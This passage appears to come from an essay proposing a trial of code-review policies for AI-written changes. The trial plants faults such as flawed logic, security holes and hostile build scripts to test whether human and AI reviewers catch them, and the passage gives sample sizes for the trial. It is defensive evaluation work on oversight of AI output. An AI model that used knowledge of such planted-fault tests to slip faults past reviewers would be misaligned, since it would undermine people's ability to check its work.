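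Researchers could plant known faults in some changes and remove them before release. The faults should include wrong logic, security flaws and hostile build scripts, since a reviewer may be good at finding one kind and poor at another. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes a similar test of whether AI reviewers miss fewer faults when they use a different model from the one that wrote the change. Human reviewers could take the same test, with and without the sandbox's records. Nagappan and Rigby at Meta are studying whether extra measures aimed at high-risk changes improve review.

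Researchers could get results from the planted faults fairly quickly. They would need about 390 faults in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a policy that catches 50% of them from one that catches 60%. Real harm is much rarer. If 1 change in 1,000 caused a serious incident, detecting a halving of that rate would take about 47,000 changes per group, or 141,000 in all. The company that He and colleagues studied produced more than that in 28 months, so a large company could run the trial.

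If full reading prevented few incidents among low-risk changes, choosing what to read by risk would be the better use of people's time. If it prevented few even among high-risk changes, StrongDM's approach would look much stronger. The researchers should also measure what the company loses when people stop reading. Six months later, they could give engineers from each group a fault in the code and time how long the engineers take to find it without an agent's help.
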